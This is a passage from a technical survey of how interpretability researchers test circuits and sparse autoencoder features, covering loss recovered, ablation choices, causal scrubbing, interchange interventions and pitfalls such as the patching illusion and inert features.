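| A | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The problem appears when A is removed. The circuit's score falls to 1, but the model's score stays at 4 because D takes over. The complement test uses only the model's score in the last row, where K is the whole circuit. It would detect a backup that worked alone, because the complement would then score 3. It misses D because D depends on a part that the test also removes.

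Adding D makes the account complete. D also passes the minimality test, but only with the right K. Removing D changes nothing while A is on, but lowers the score from 4 to 1 if A has already been removed. A researcher who removed one part at a time from the intact circuit would wrongly discard D.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the general problem with three kinds of logic gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate, so it leaves out backups. For completeness, removing the circuit must break the behaviour. The smallest circuit that meets this test contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate, because removing one input is enough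 to disable the gate. A search that optimises for small size and only one of faithfulness and completeness will tend to return an incomplete account.

### Loss recovered by a whole dictionary

Researchers can also test the faithfulness of an entire SAE, without choosing a behaviour or a circuit. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. The usual measure of prediction is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a standard formula:

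loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and L_zero is the loss when the activations are set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstructions leave the average loss unchanged.

The fraction of loss recovered can make a poor reconstruction look good, because its baseline is the loss after zeroing the residual stream, which wrecks the model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. They thought it more natural to measure the training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstructions, which was only 10% of GPT-4's.

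Both results can be true at once. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model has a loss of 2.0 and that loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would then have a loss of 2.24, which is 12% higher. If replacing the original model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions also raises its loss to 2.24, and replacing them with zero raises it to 15.3, the loss recovered is (15.3 − 2.24)/(15.3 − 2.0), or 98.2%. A baseline that raises the loss less would give a lower score. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the activations with their mean instead of zero. If that gave a loss of 7.0 here, the same SAE would score 95%.

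The raw increase in loss does not depend on a choice of baseline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured increases of 0.08 to 0.24 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) in nine models, from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B. This corresponds to an 8 to 21% fall in the geometric mean probability of the correct token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, letting the activations' main direction of variation bypass the SAE cut the increase by 44%, so that one direction accounted for much of the damage. In the other models, the reduction was at most 11%.

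An SAE can also score above 1. The SAE in *ScopeSAE* (2026) reached 1.03 because the model predicted text slightly better with the reconstructions than with its own activations. This SAE may improve text prediction, but it doesn't reproduce the model perfectly. Loss compares the model's predictions with the text, so the average can stay the same when an SAE improves some predictions and worsens others. KL divergence between the predictions made with and without the reconstructions would detect these changes, and Gao and colleagues also measured it.

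Reconstruction scores have the practical advantage of being repeatable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared variants of one SAE design across training seeds and checkpoints. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished differences between the variants from chance, including the four core reconstruction metrics. But two kinds of reconstruction score can rank the same SAEs in opposite orders. The SAEs in *ReSAE* (2026) explained less of the variance in the activations than standard ones, yet preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once.

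### A certificate for SAE reconstructions

Loss measured on a sample leaves open how the SAE does on new text. In June 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived a guarantee that covers it. Their starting point is the inequality

R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη

R is the average loss on new text, in bits per token. M is the original model, and h is a proxy that runs on SAE reconstructions and may use only the features that appeared in a calibration sample. The reconstruction gap ε is the average absolute difference in loss between M and a version of M that runs on SAE reconstructions without this restriction. The support mismatch η is the probability that a new passage needs a feature that did not appear in the calibration sample. Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, which is finite because the researchers mix every prediction with a uniform guess.

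The proof first replaces the model with its SAE version, which changes the average loss by at most ε. It then restricts the SAE to the pool, which changes nothing when the pool contains every feature a passage needs, and changes the loss by at most Δ when it doesn't. Researchers can only estimate these quantities from a sample, so the final certificate adds a margin for sampling error.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the proxy's loss was 6.21 bits, the gap 0.92 and the mismatch term 0.05, which gives 7.17. With 10,000 passages, the sampling margin raised the bound to 7.92. The model's own measured loss was about 5.3. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also computed a stricter bound, with a margin large enough to cover every possible pool of the same size. They then looked for the first sample size at which the stricter bound became "non-vacuous", meaning lower than the loss of a uniform guess over the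 whole vocabulary:

| Model | Passages | Measured loss | Bound | Stricter bound | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

Beating a uniform guess is a very weak requirement. If a proxy ignored context, predicted from overall token frequency, and had a loss of 10 bits, its gap from Llama's loss of 5.3 would be about 4.7, and the bound would be about 14.7 before sampling margins. The bound would still be non-vacuous, even though the proxy captures nothing the model does with context.

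The results for individual layers of Llama-3-8B support the same conclusion. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the reconstructions were so poor that no amount of data could make the certificate non-vacuous. Layer 20 passed with 450,000 passages, but the SAE version chose the same most likely token as the original model only 36% of the time. Even at layer 30, the two agreed only 67% of the time.

The certificate is most useful for ruling SAEs out, as it did at the early layers. It also separates the reasons for failure. For example, Llama's mismatch rate was 25% with a small calibration sample, and more calibration text cut it to 0.3% but barely changed the reconstruction gap. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal do not claim that a pass shows that the features are interpretable or causally correct. A direct measurement also gives a tighter bound on the model's loss than the certificate does.

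### How the ablation method changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the score of the indirect object circuit with several reasonable methods. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. Resampling activations instead of using their mean tended to lower it, as did ablating heads at every token position instead of only at those the circuit doesn't specify. Scores could fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The method closest to the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, gave a median score well above 100%.

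A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, so the circuit scores 89%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues took the percentages first and got substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

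Averages can also hide large errors. If the model scores 4 on both of two prompts and the circuit scores 7 and 1, F(M) and F(C) are equal, although the circuit is off by 3 each time. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few extreme cases scored tens of thousands of percent. The definition of a systematic account avoids this problem by measuring the distance on each input before averaging, though the worst cases still need reporting separately.

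Some of the disagreement between methods arises because they differ in what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling from another input leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation deletes it and makes the connection seem essential. Both results are correct, but zero ablation makes tracking positions part of the task to be explained. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss parts of the known circuit, but they recovered it perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to search for the circuit and to define the correct one.

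### Statistical tests of six circuits

An 87% score is also hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. They use three strict ones:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as the reverse. The tests allowed a deviation of 10 percentage points from an even chance.
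- Independence: after removal of the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the original model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing.

The three tests were applied to six published circuits. The two from models compiled from known programs passed all three. An induction circuit from a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit for completing Python documentation, also from a small transformer, passed only the minimality test. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, one for identifying indirect objects and one for choosing a later year, failed all three.

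GPT-2's year and indirect object circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the year circuit without lowering its faithfulness, and about 20% from the indirect object circuit with little effect.

Wang and colleagues used a different test, so that result does not necessarily contradict the minimality they found. They tested heads, accepted small effects and could choose a K that made each head matter. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested connections one at a time with the rest of the circuit intact, which makes a backup look useless.

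Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a circuit passes when the data do not show a violation, and the researchers did not study how often the tests miss one. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the full model did better on each input, so a circuit whose scores are far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass.

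### Structure in the reconstruction error

SAE errors are partly predictable, so a mechanistic account can't dismiss them as random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regression to predict the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from the original activations. Depending on the SAE, this explained 70 to 95% of the variation in the size of the error and 15 to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself. Large SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as small ones.

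Engels and colleagues split "dark matter", which is what SAEs leave unexplained, into a part that a linear regression predicts and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the remainder barely changed in size as the SAEs grew. If the trend continues, bigger dictionaries alone will not eliminate it. Each part increased the model's loss in proportion to its size, so later layers are sensitive to both.

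Sparsity itself may cause some of the error. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that when variation is spread evenly over many perpendicular directions, an SAE that can activate only a fixed number of features recovers a share of it that shrinks towards zero as the number of directions grows. The SAE can still recover a strong signal that lies along a single direction. If a model computes with information spread over many directions, an SAE will therefore tend to miss that information while producing clean features for everything else.

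Researchers disagree somewhat about how harmful SAE errors are. Engels and colleagues cite an experiment in which the errors damaged the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. In follow-up work, this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors may therefore be no more damaging than other realistic changes, but they still affect the model's predictions.

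The size of the dark matter also depends on how it is measured. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in their superposition survey that some papers use "dark matter" to mean unexplained variance, while others use it to mean the share of attribution paths that pass through error nodes. The two measures can differ greatly because a direction with little variance may strongly affect the output.

### Why a wrong mechanism can score well

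Faithfulness tests compare outputs, and different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The comparison also uses a model that researchers have altered, which can favour the wrong circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined this by replacing parts of known circuits with other components to make many circuits of equal size. They ranked these circuits by faithfulness, measured with KL divergence, and by how often each answered correctly on new prompts. An answer normally counted as correct if it matched the intact model's, but when the task was to choose a later year, any year later than the one in the prompt counted.

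With resampling, the circuit that scored as more faithful gave worse answers in 4 to 8% of pairs across four language-model tasks. Among circuits found by four automatic discovery methods, the figure was 13 to 24%, depending on the method. It could be much higher with zero ablation. On the later-year task, the circuit that scored as more faithful gave worse answers in 53% of the pairs of altered circuits, and in those pairs it chose a later year about 26 percentage points less often than the other circuit.

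Some of these conflicts may not be errors, because a tiny change in probability can flip a close answer while a larger change elsewhere leaves the answer the same. The answer test also uses ablated circuits, so it is an imperfect standard. But Geng and colleagues also tested small models whose mechanisms are known. On one such task, zero ablation misranked 72% of the comparisons between the true circuit and an altered one, with an average loss of 61 points. Resampling misranked only 1%.

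Geng and colleagues call the cause "context distortion". The parts that remain on receive replacement signals from the parts that are off, so they compute under unusual conditions. A circuit may score well because it works with those signals, rather than because the model normally uses it. When the researchers restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 persistent misrankings reversed. They had chosen these 100 cases, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't show how many misrankings context distortion accounts for.

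Outperforming random circuits is not enough to establish which connections belong to a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined 75 structurally different circuits for subject-verb agreement, and each beat all 100 random circuits of the same size. As the title suggests, the 75 circuits may be versions of a single mechanism.

A circuit with exactly the right parts can still have a false explanation. Researchers calculate F(C) by running the model's own heads or features, without using their descriptions of them. If Wang and colleagues had switched their descriptions of the name movers and the heads that detect repeated names, F(C) would still have been 3.10. To test the descriptions, researchers have to use the stated mechanism to determine which activations to swap.

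## Causal scrubbing and related tests of the stated mechanism

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable. If two inputs give the same value at some step of the explanation, exchanging their activations at that step should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a procedure that makes all such swaps together and measures how much the model's performance drops.

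### How causal scrubbing works

A hypothesis has three parts:

- G is a graph of the model's own computation. Researchers may group components or split a sum into terms, as long as G gives the same result as the model on every input in the dataset.
- I is the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes compute things people can state, such as "the first number is above 3".
- c is the correspondence, which matches each node of I to a different node of G and keeps the connections between them.

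Anything in G without a counterpart in I counts as unimportant. In Redwood's example, the input is three numbers, x1, x2 and x3, and a true-or-false label. G has nodes A, B and C, which all feed into D. According to the interpretation, A checks whether x1 is above 3, B checks whether x2 is above 3, and D is true if either check succeeds. C and x3 should not matter.

The procedure picks a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output. At each node it draws a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then repeats the process for the nodes feeding into that one:

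| Needed for | The new input must | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | agree with (5, 6, 7) that at least one check succeeds | (2, 9, 1) |
| A | agree with (2, 9, 1) that x1 is not above 3 | (1, 7, 8) |
| B | agree with (2, 9, 1) that x2 is above 3 | (6, 4, 0) |
| C | meet no condition | (3, 3, 5) |
| x2 and x3, as read by A | meet no condition | (7, 2, 6) |
| x1 and x3, as read by B | meet no condition | (0, 8, 2) |

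The model therefore computes A on (1, 2, 6), B on (0, 4, 2) and C on (3, 3, 5), and D combines the results. If the hypothesis is right, A is false and B is true, so D is true, as it was for the reference input. A was true for the reference input, but under the hypothesis, only the OR matters once D has run.

Suppose that B really checks whether x2 is above 5. It now receives 4 and returns false, D becomes false as well, and the answer no longer fits the reference input's label. Over many random draws, such mistakes raise the average loss. The usual score is

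loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the inputs. If the model's loss is 0.5, the randomised loss is 3.5 and the scrubbed loss is 1.1, the hypothesis recovers (3.5 − 1.1)/(3.5 − 0.5), or 80%. The score isn't a true fraction, since it can be negative or exceed 100%.

Causal scrubbing resamples activations, rather than zeroing or averaging them, because calling a component "unimportant" means only that it carries no relevant information about the particular input. The model may still depend on the component having its usual range of values.

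### Parentheses and induction

Redwood Research first applied the test to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Its core hypothesis was that three attention heads supply the important information. Two check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and one checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.

The hypothesis that included the check on the first parenthesis recovered 93% of the loss. An earlier version without this check had already recovered 88%, so a high score did not mean that the description of the heads was right. Scores fell as the hypothesis became more detailed, to 88% when it specified how the two counting heads get their information, 84% when it specified this for the depth head, and 72% when it specified both. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, here up to 51 different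 inputs in a single run, and each swap can lower the score if the hypothesis is wrong.

The 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than a predictor could get by ignoring the string. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so always giving "balanced" a probability of 26% would produce a loss of about 0.57. The intact model's loss was 0.0003, and the loss with shuffled labels was 4.30. The scrubbed model was still right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so much of its loss came from confident mistakes.

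The other test case was induction in a model with two attention layers. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to determine which token to attend to, then copies a value from that token. In the standard explanation, the query and value come directly from the tokens, while the key comes from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a loss of 0.160 on tokens where induction is often useful. The loss on these tokens rose to 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs came from unrelated text. The percentages below are shares of that 0.053 increase, so they can't be compared with the scores for parentheses.

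| Information left intact | Query only tested | Key only tested | Value only tested | All tested together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| First-layer heads added, with attention patterns from other text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens added for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
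| Three of those heads approximated for the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The best-known mechanism in language models thus explained about a third of the effect in this model. The hypothesis with the highest score isn't the best explanation. It scores 91% partly because it leaves the behavior of four of the heads almost entirely unspecified. The final version scores five points lower but includes a more specific claim, that three of those heads act as though they always attended to the current token.

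Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the work's core contribution was its negative results about interpretability, and that these results led the team to abandon the field a few months later. He also doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. A commenter replied that the method had confirmed some explanations of toy models, including one of a network trained on modular arithmetic.

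### Scrubbing an SAE hypothesis

The last induction hypothesis writes each of the three heads' outputs as an approximation plus a remainder, and takes the remainder from another text. A hypothesis about SAE features can have the same form:

h = (b_dec + named features) + (unnamed features + e)

An interpretation of how a model chooses between "is" and "are" might have one node, "the subject is plural", which corresponds to the sum of twelve named features. Scrubbing would replace that sum with its value from a random sentence whose subject has the same grammatical number, and replace the rest of the activation with its value from any random sentence. If the model still chooses the right verb, the named features carry the relevant information and the choice needs nothing from the rest of the activation.

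Resampling the error is a fairer test than deleting it. In the earlier toy example, the activation (2.2, 1.2) had an error of (0.2, 0.2), and deleting this error lowered the score for "quoi" by 0.8. Another input, with the activation (1.5, 0.1), has an error of (0.2, 0.1). Replacing the first input's error with this one gives (2.2, 1.1) and lowers the score by only 0.1. Most of the error here is a constant offset caused by shrinkage. This offset affects the score but carries almost no information about the input.

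Writing the hypothesis this way implies that the error has no structure relevant to the behaviour. Engels and colleagues found that SAE errors are partly predictable from the activations, which makes this doubtful for many SAEs, though predictable structure need not matter for every behaviour. If later layers compensate for an error or use information in it, resampling will break that relationship and lower the score.

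Two details of the set-up can distort the result. Feature strengths are continuous, but causal scrubbing only swaps values that are exactly equal under the interpretation, so researchers must group strengths into bands or describe the feature with a category such as singular or plural. They should also draw the unnamed features and the error both from the same sentence. If two error terms are always equal and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. Drawing them independently reduces this to 2, so the scrubbed model has less interference than the real one and the hypothesis looks better than it should.

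Very few published tests of this kind use SAE features, and most interventions on those features are ablations, steering or patching. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) comes closer in method but studied ordinary channels of an image-processing network. The hypothesis was that 11 channels track the position of a piece of cheese. Replacing their activations with those from another maze barely changed the network's behaviour if the cheese was in the same place, but changed it significantly if the cheese was elsewhere. The test covered one point in the network, so it did not check how the network computes the cheese's position.

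### False hypotheses that pass

Averages can hide errors in causal scrubbing, as they can in ordinary faithfulness scores. Suppose the right answer is x + s, where s is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a model always returns x + s + 3. Its average absolute error is 3. To test the false hypothesis that s is unimportant, causal scrubbing resamples s. The output then stays the same half the time, rises by 2 a quarter of the time and falls by 2 a quarter of the time. The corresponding errors are 3, 5 and 1, which still average 3, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing the model's outputs on each input before and after scrubbing would show that half of them had changed.

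Scrubbing under a false hypothesis can improve a model's performance by giving it information it never had. For example, a model might be unable to work out the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and so guess on easy ones and answer "don't know" on hard ones. Suppose the hypothesis is that its output represents the guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. For a hard question whose answer is yes, scrubbing may then substitute an easy question on which the model guessed yes, which makes the output correct. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the scrubbed model gets about half the hard ones right and none wrong.

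Some hypotheses pass because they permit few swaps or none. An interpretation with a single node, "whatever the model outputs", allows swaps only between inputs with the same output, so it scores perfectly and explains nothing. The dataset can also limit swaps. If the hypothesis is that only certain names at certain positions matter, and only one text in the dataset has those names in those positions, the procedure can only replace that text with itself. A score is much easier to judge when it is reported with the number of alternatives available for each swap.

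The test also cannot distinguish between interpretations that group the same inputs as equivalent. If every French text in a dataset is also a legal text, and vice versa, the labels "French" and "legal" permit exactly the same swaps. Adding texts for which the labels differ solves this. A reply to *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* points out that the test can distinguish between two methods that give the same result, such as quicksort and mergesort, unless the interpretation treats sorting as a single node. An interpretation that lists the intermediate steps of quicksort will fail the test if the model uses mergesort.

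Leaving out components that oppose the answer, such as the negative name movers, can inflate this score just as it inflates faithfulness. As a safeguard, Redwood Research suggests having an adversary add details to the hypothesis. If an accurate addition changes the score substantially, the original hypothesis missed something important. One unsolved part of this proposal is how to combine two hypotheses that divide the model's computation differently.

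### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

In causal scrubbing, researchers swap values that should be equivalent under the stated mechanism and predict that the model's behavior will not change. The values swapped in an interchange intervention may differ, so researchers must predict what the change will be.

In the OR example, take (1, 2, 6) as the base input, for which both checks fail, and (8, 0, 4) as the source input, for which A succeeds. A researcher patches A's activation from the source run into the base run. The same swap in the proposed algorithm gives "true OR false", which is true, so the model's answer should change from false to true. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the model and the algorithm agree.

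Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, place this test in a general theory that also covers ablation, patching and causal scrubbing. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a model if intervening on the model and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The theory defines a match, but researchers still have to choose which interventions to try. A single interchange leaves the rest of the model intact, so it may miss a backup mechanism that causal scrubbing would disrupt. However, causal scrubbing does not test whether changing a value produces the right change in the output.

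Researchers also need to know which part of the model corresponds to each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers can miss a real structure if they test the wrong alignments. Distributed alignment search addresses this by learning a rotation of the activations so that swapping a few rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Learning the alignment creates a new problem. Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, some alignment map can match any neural network to any algorithm if the map's complexity is unlimited. In their experiments, such maps gave randomly initialised language models 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect object task, which those models cannot perform.

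Suppose, for example, that a network with random weights gives each of four inputs a different activation. A flexible enough map can act as a lookup table that assigns each activation whatever values of A and B the algorithm requires. If some activation happens to make the network produce the output required after a swap, the map's inverse can return that activation, in which case the map rather than the network implements the algorithm.

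One reply is that the result concerns unrestricted maps, whereas alignment search normally uses rotations, which cannot store an arbitrary lookup table. Researchers can also fit the map on some inputs, freeze it and test it on others that require it to generalise. This reply adequately defends many practical uses of the method, but it makes the conclusion depend on an assumption about how models encode information, usually that they do so linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction alone doesn't supply this assumption, and that without it there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

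An SAE is a much more restricted map than the learned rotation used in distributed alignment search, because its training does not use the variables that researchers later look for. This reduces the risk of fitting an algorithm to a network that doesn't implement it, but the SAE may also miss the variable. In 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) used interchange interventions to score how well both approaches located variables from a known algorithm inside language models. Distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features did no better than neurons (the raw coordinates of the activation). Alignment search has the advantage of supervision over SAE features, but neurons do not.

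### The patching illusion

Even a simple linear map can mislead. In a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, patching along a diagonal switched on a normally inactive direction. Lin and Liu (2026) report in *Position* that Makelov and colleagues got the expected change by patching what appeared to be the right direction, then got the same change from a perpendicular direction in the same subspace. The effect therefore couldn't identify the direction the model normally relied on.

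Causal scrubbing does not necessarily catch this illusion. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, and only the third carries the real signal. Suppose a hypothesis says instead that the diagonal between the first two coordinates carries the signal, and that everything else is unimportant. Scrubbing would combine the diagonal part of one input with the remainder of another:

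| Diagonal part from | Remainder from | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The output always follows the diagonal part, so the false hypothesis passes with no errors. In the third row, the remainder contains both the real signal and a −1 that cancels it. The two mixed activations never occur naturally.

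Tests of SAE hypotheses can also create activations the model would not normally produce, because they may take the named features from one input and the rest of the activation from another. Swapping whole activations avoids this problem, since the model produced each one, but it cannot test a claim about particular features. For those claims, researchers can check whether the mixed activations resemble natural ones and whether the model's later layers process them through the usual pathways.

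### Features that match a direction but never fire

Many SAE evaluations test whether the dictionary contains a direction close to a known one, without intervening on the model. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested how much researchers can learn from such a match about what the features do. Bal's toy model compresses 32 inputs into eight dimensions and learns to represent 22 of them well. Bal counted an input as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some SAE feature.

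In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matches were causally inert, meaning that the matched feature never fired when the input was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of 22 were inert, including matches with cosine similarity up to 0.9998.

Part of the explanation is that the toy model often stores two inputs in opposite directions, d and −d. If sign is ignored, a single SAE feature with direction d matches both. But when the second input is present, the feature's value before the ReLU is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. Ablating the feature then has no effect, though subtracting d still steers the model towards the second input. Bal found five such pairs, and in each the feature was useless for monitoring one of the inputs but very effective for steering the model towards it. Better training did not remove this kind of inertness. In another kind, other features took all the places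 that the TopK rule allows, mostly because the SAE was poor.

A signed similarity would have prevented the mistake with opposite directions, so some of the inertness reflects a lenient definition of recovery. It would not help when a correctly oriented feature loses the TopK competition. Bal also tried 83 hand-written concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Seven met the standard for recovery, and one of these was inert. With so few cases, the true rate of inertness among recovered concepts could be from under 1% to almost 60%.

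Most researchers instead choose features from their activations, picking those that are most active or most closely correlated with a behaviour. This method can also fail. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of a small recurrent puzzle-solving network, ablating the most active SAE features disrupted behaviour no more than ablating the same number of random ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that ablating nine features selected for their link to a task, which the model had to infer from examples in its prompt, reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

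Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why activity and correlation are unreliable guides to the effect of an intervention. They define that effect, to a first approximation, as

α = average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

Here Δ(h) is the edit to the activation, F is the model output, and the gradient ∇F(h) gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate of h. A discovery score based on ordinary prompts uses only the activations and outputs that occur on those prompts. Suppose h₂ is always zero in the data. Then F = h₁ and F = h₁ + 5h₂ fit the data equally well and give the same correlations, but raising h₂ by 1 leaves the first function's output unchanged and raises the second's by 5.

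Guo and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If any part of the average edit lies outside the directions along which the observed activations vary, and the class of possible functions is broad enough, observational scores cannot determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect. In their data, nearly all of the typical steering edit lay outside those directions, partly because they analysed prompts in groups of at most 11, whose activations can vary along no more than ten directions.

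They also compare α with the effect predicted by a linear probe, a regression of the output on a feature's activation. The gap between the two has exactly three sources:

- The regression slope across prompts may differ from the model's average local sensitivity.
- The activations that vary together with the feature may differ from those the intervention changes. A probe that reads only the last token, for example, predicts no effect from ablating a feature that fires only on earlier ones.
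- The size of the edit may be related to the model's sensitivity, as when a feature is most active on the prompts where ablating it matters most.

In four pairs of models and SAEs, the median ratio between the probe's coefficient and the actual sensitivity ranged from tens to hundreds. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the effect's direction correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

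Despite this result, researchers with access to the model can estimate the effects by computing the gradient or measure them by carrying out the intervention. The gradient is only a local approximation, so large edits need to be tested directly. Even when an effect is measured accurately, the intervention may produce the behaviour differently from how the model normally does, as the patching illusion shows.

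### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu argue that this gap exists across the whole field. Researchers report a validation score, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, and treat it as evidence for a causal mechanism without stating the assumptions this inference requires. Economists call these identification assumptions, the conditions under which data can single out one causal explanation. For SAEs, Lin and Liu list four: the dictionary recovers the model's true components, its features don't divide into simpler ones, each feature represents one concept, and no causally relevant feature is missing.

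Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them partially. Five papers used a validation score as causal support without separating it from identification, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept them separate. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the field.

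A larger audit, in which two coders assessed 30 papers, also found no dedicated sections. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal a section in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The audit is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is.

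The argument doesn't depend on those counts. Lin and Liu want any paper making a causal claim to say so, name its strategy for identifying the cause, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For an SAE hypothesis that recovers 80% of the loss, one such assumption is that combining the named features with the rest of another input's activations does not activate a dormant pathway. If it does, the 80% may measure how well the features can control the behaviour instead of how the model produces it.

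## Sampling features at random instead of selecting them

The tests so far check one hypothesis at a time, usually about features that a researcher picked because they looked promising. SAE papers often make the broader claim that most features in a dictionary are interpretable, which hand-picked examples can't support. If only 1% of the features in a dictionary of a million were interpretable, a paper could still choose its best fifty examples from 10,000. Those fifty would look just as good as fifty chosen from a dictionary where every feature was interpretable, so they give almost no reason to believe one possibility over the other.

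Chosen features can also fit their labels less well than they seem to. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions a feature that researchers took to mean "God". Such a feature might turn out to activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

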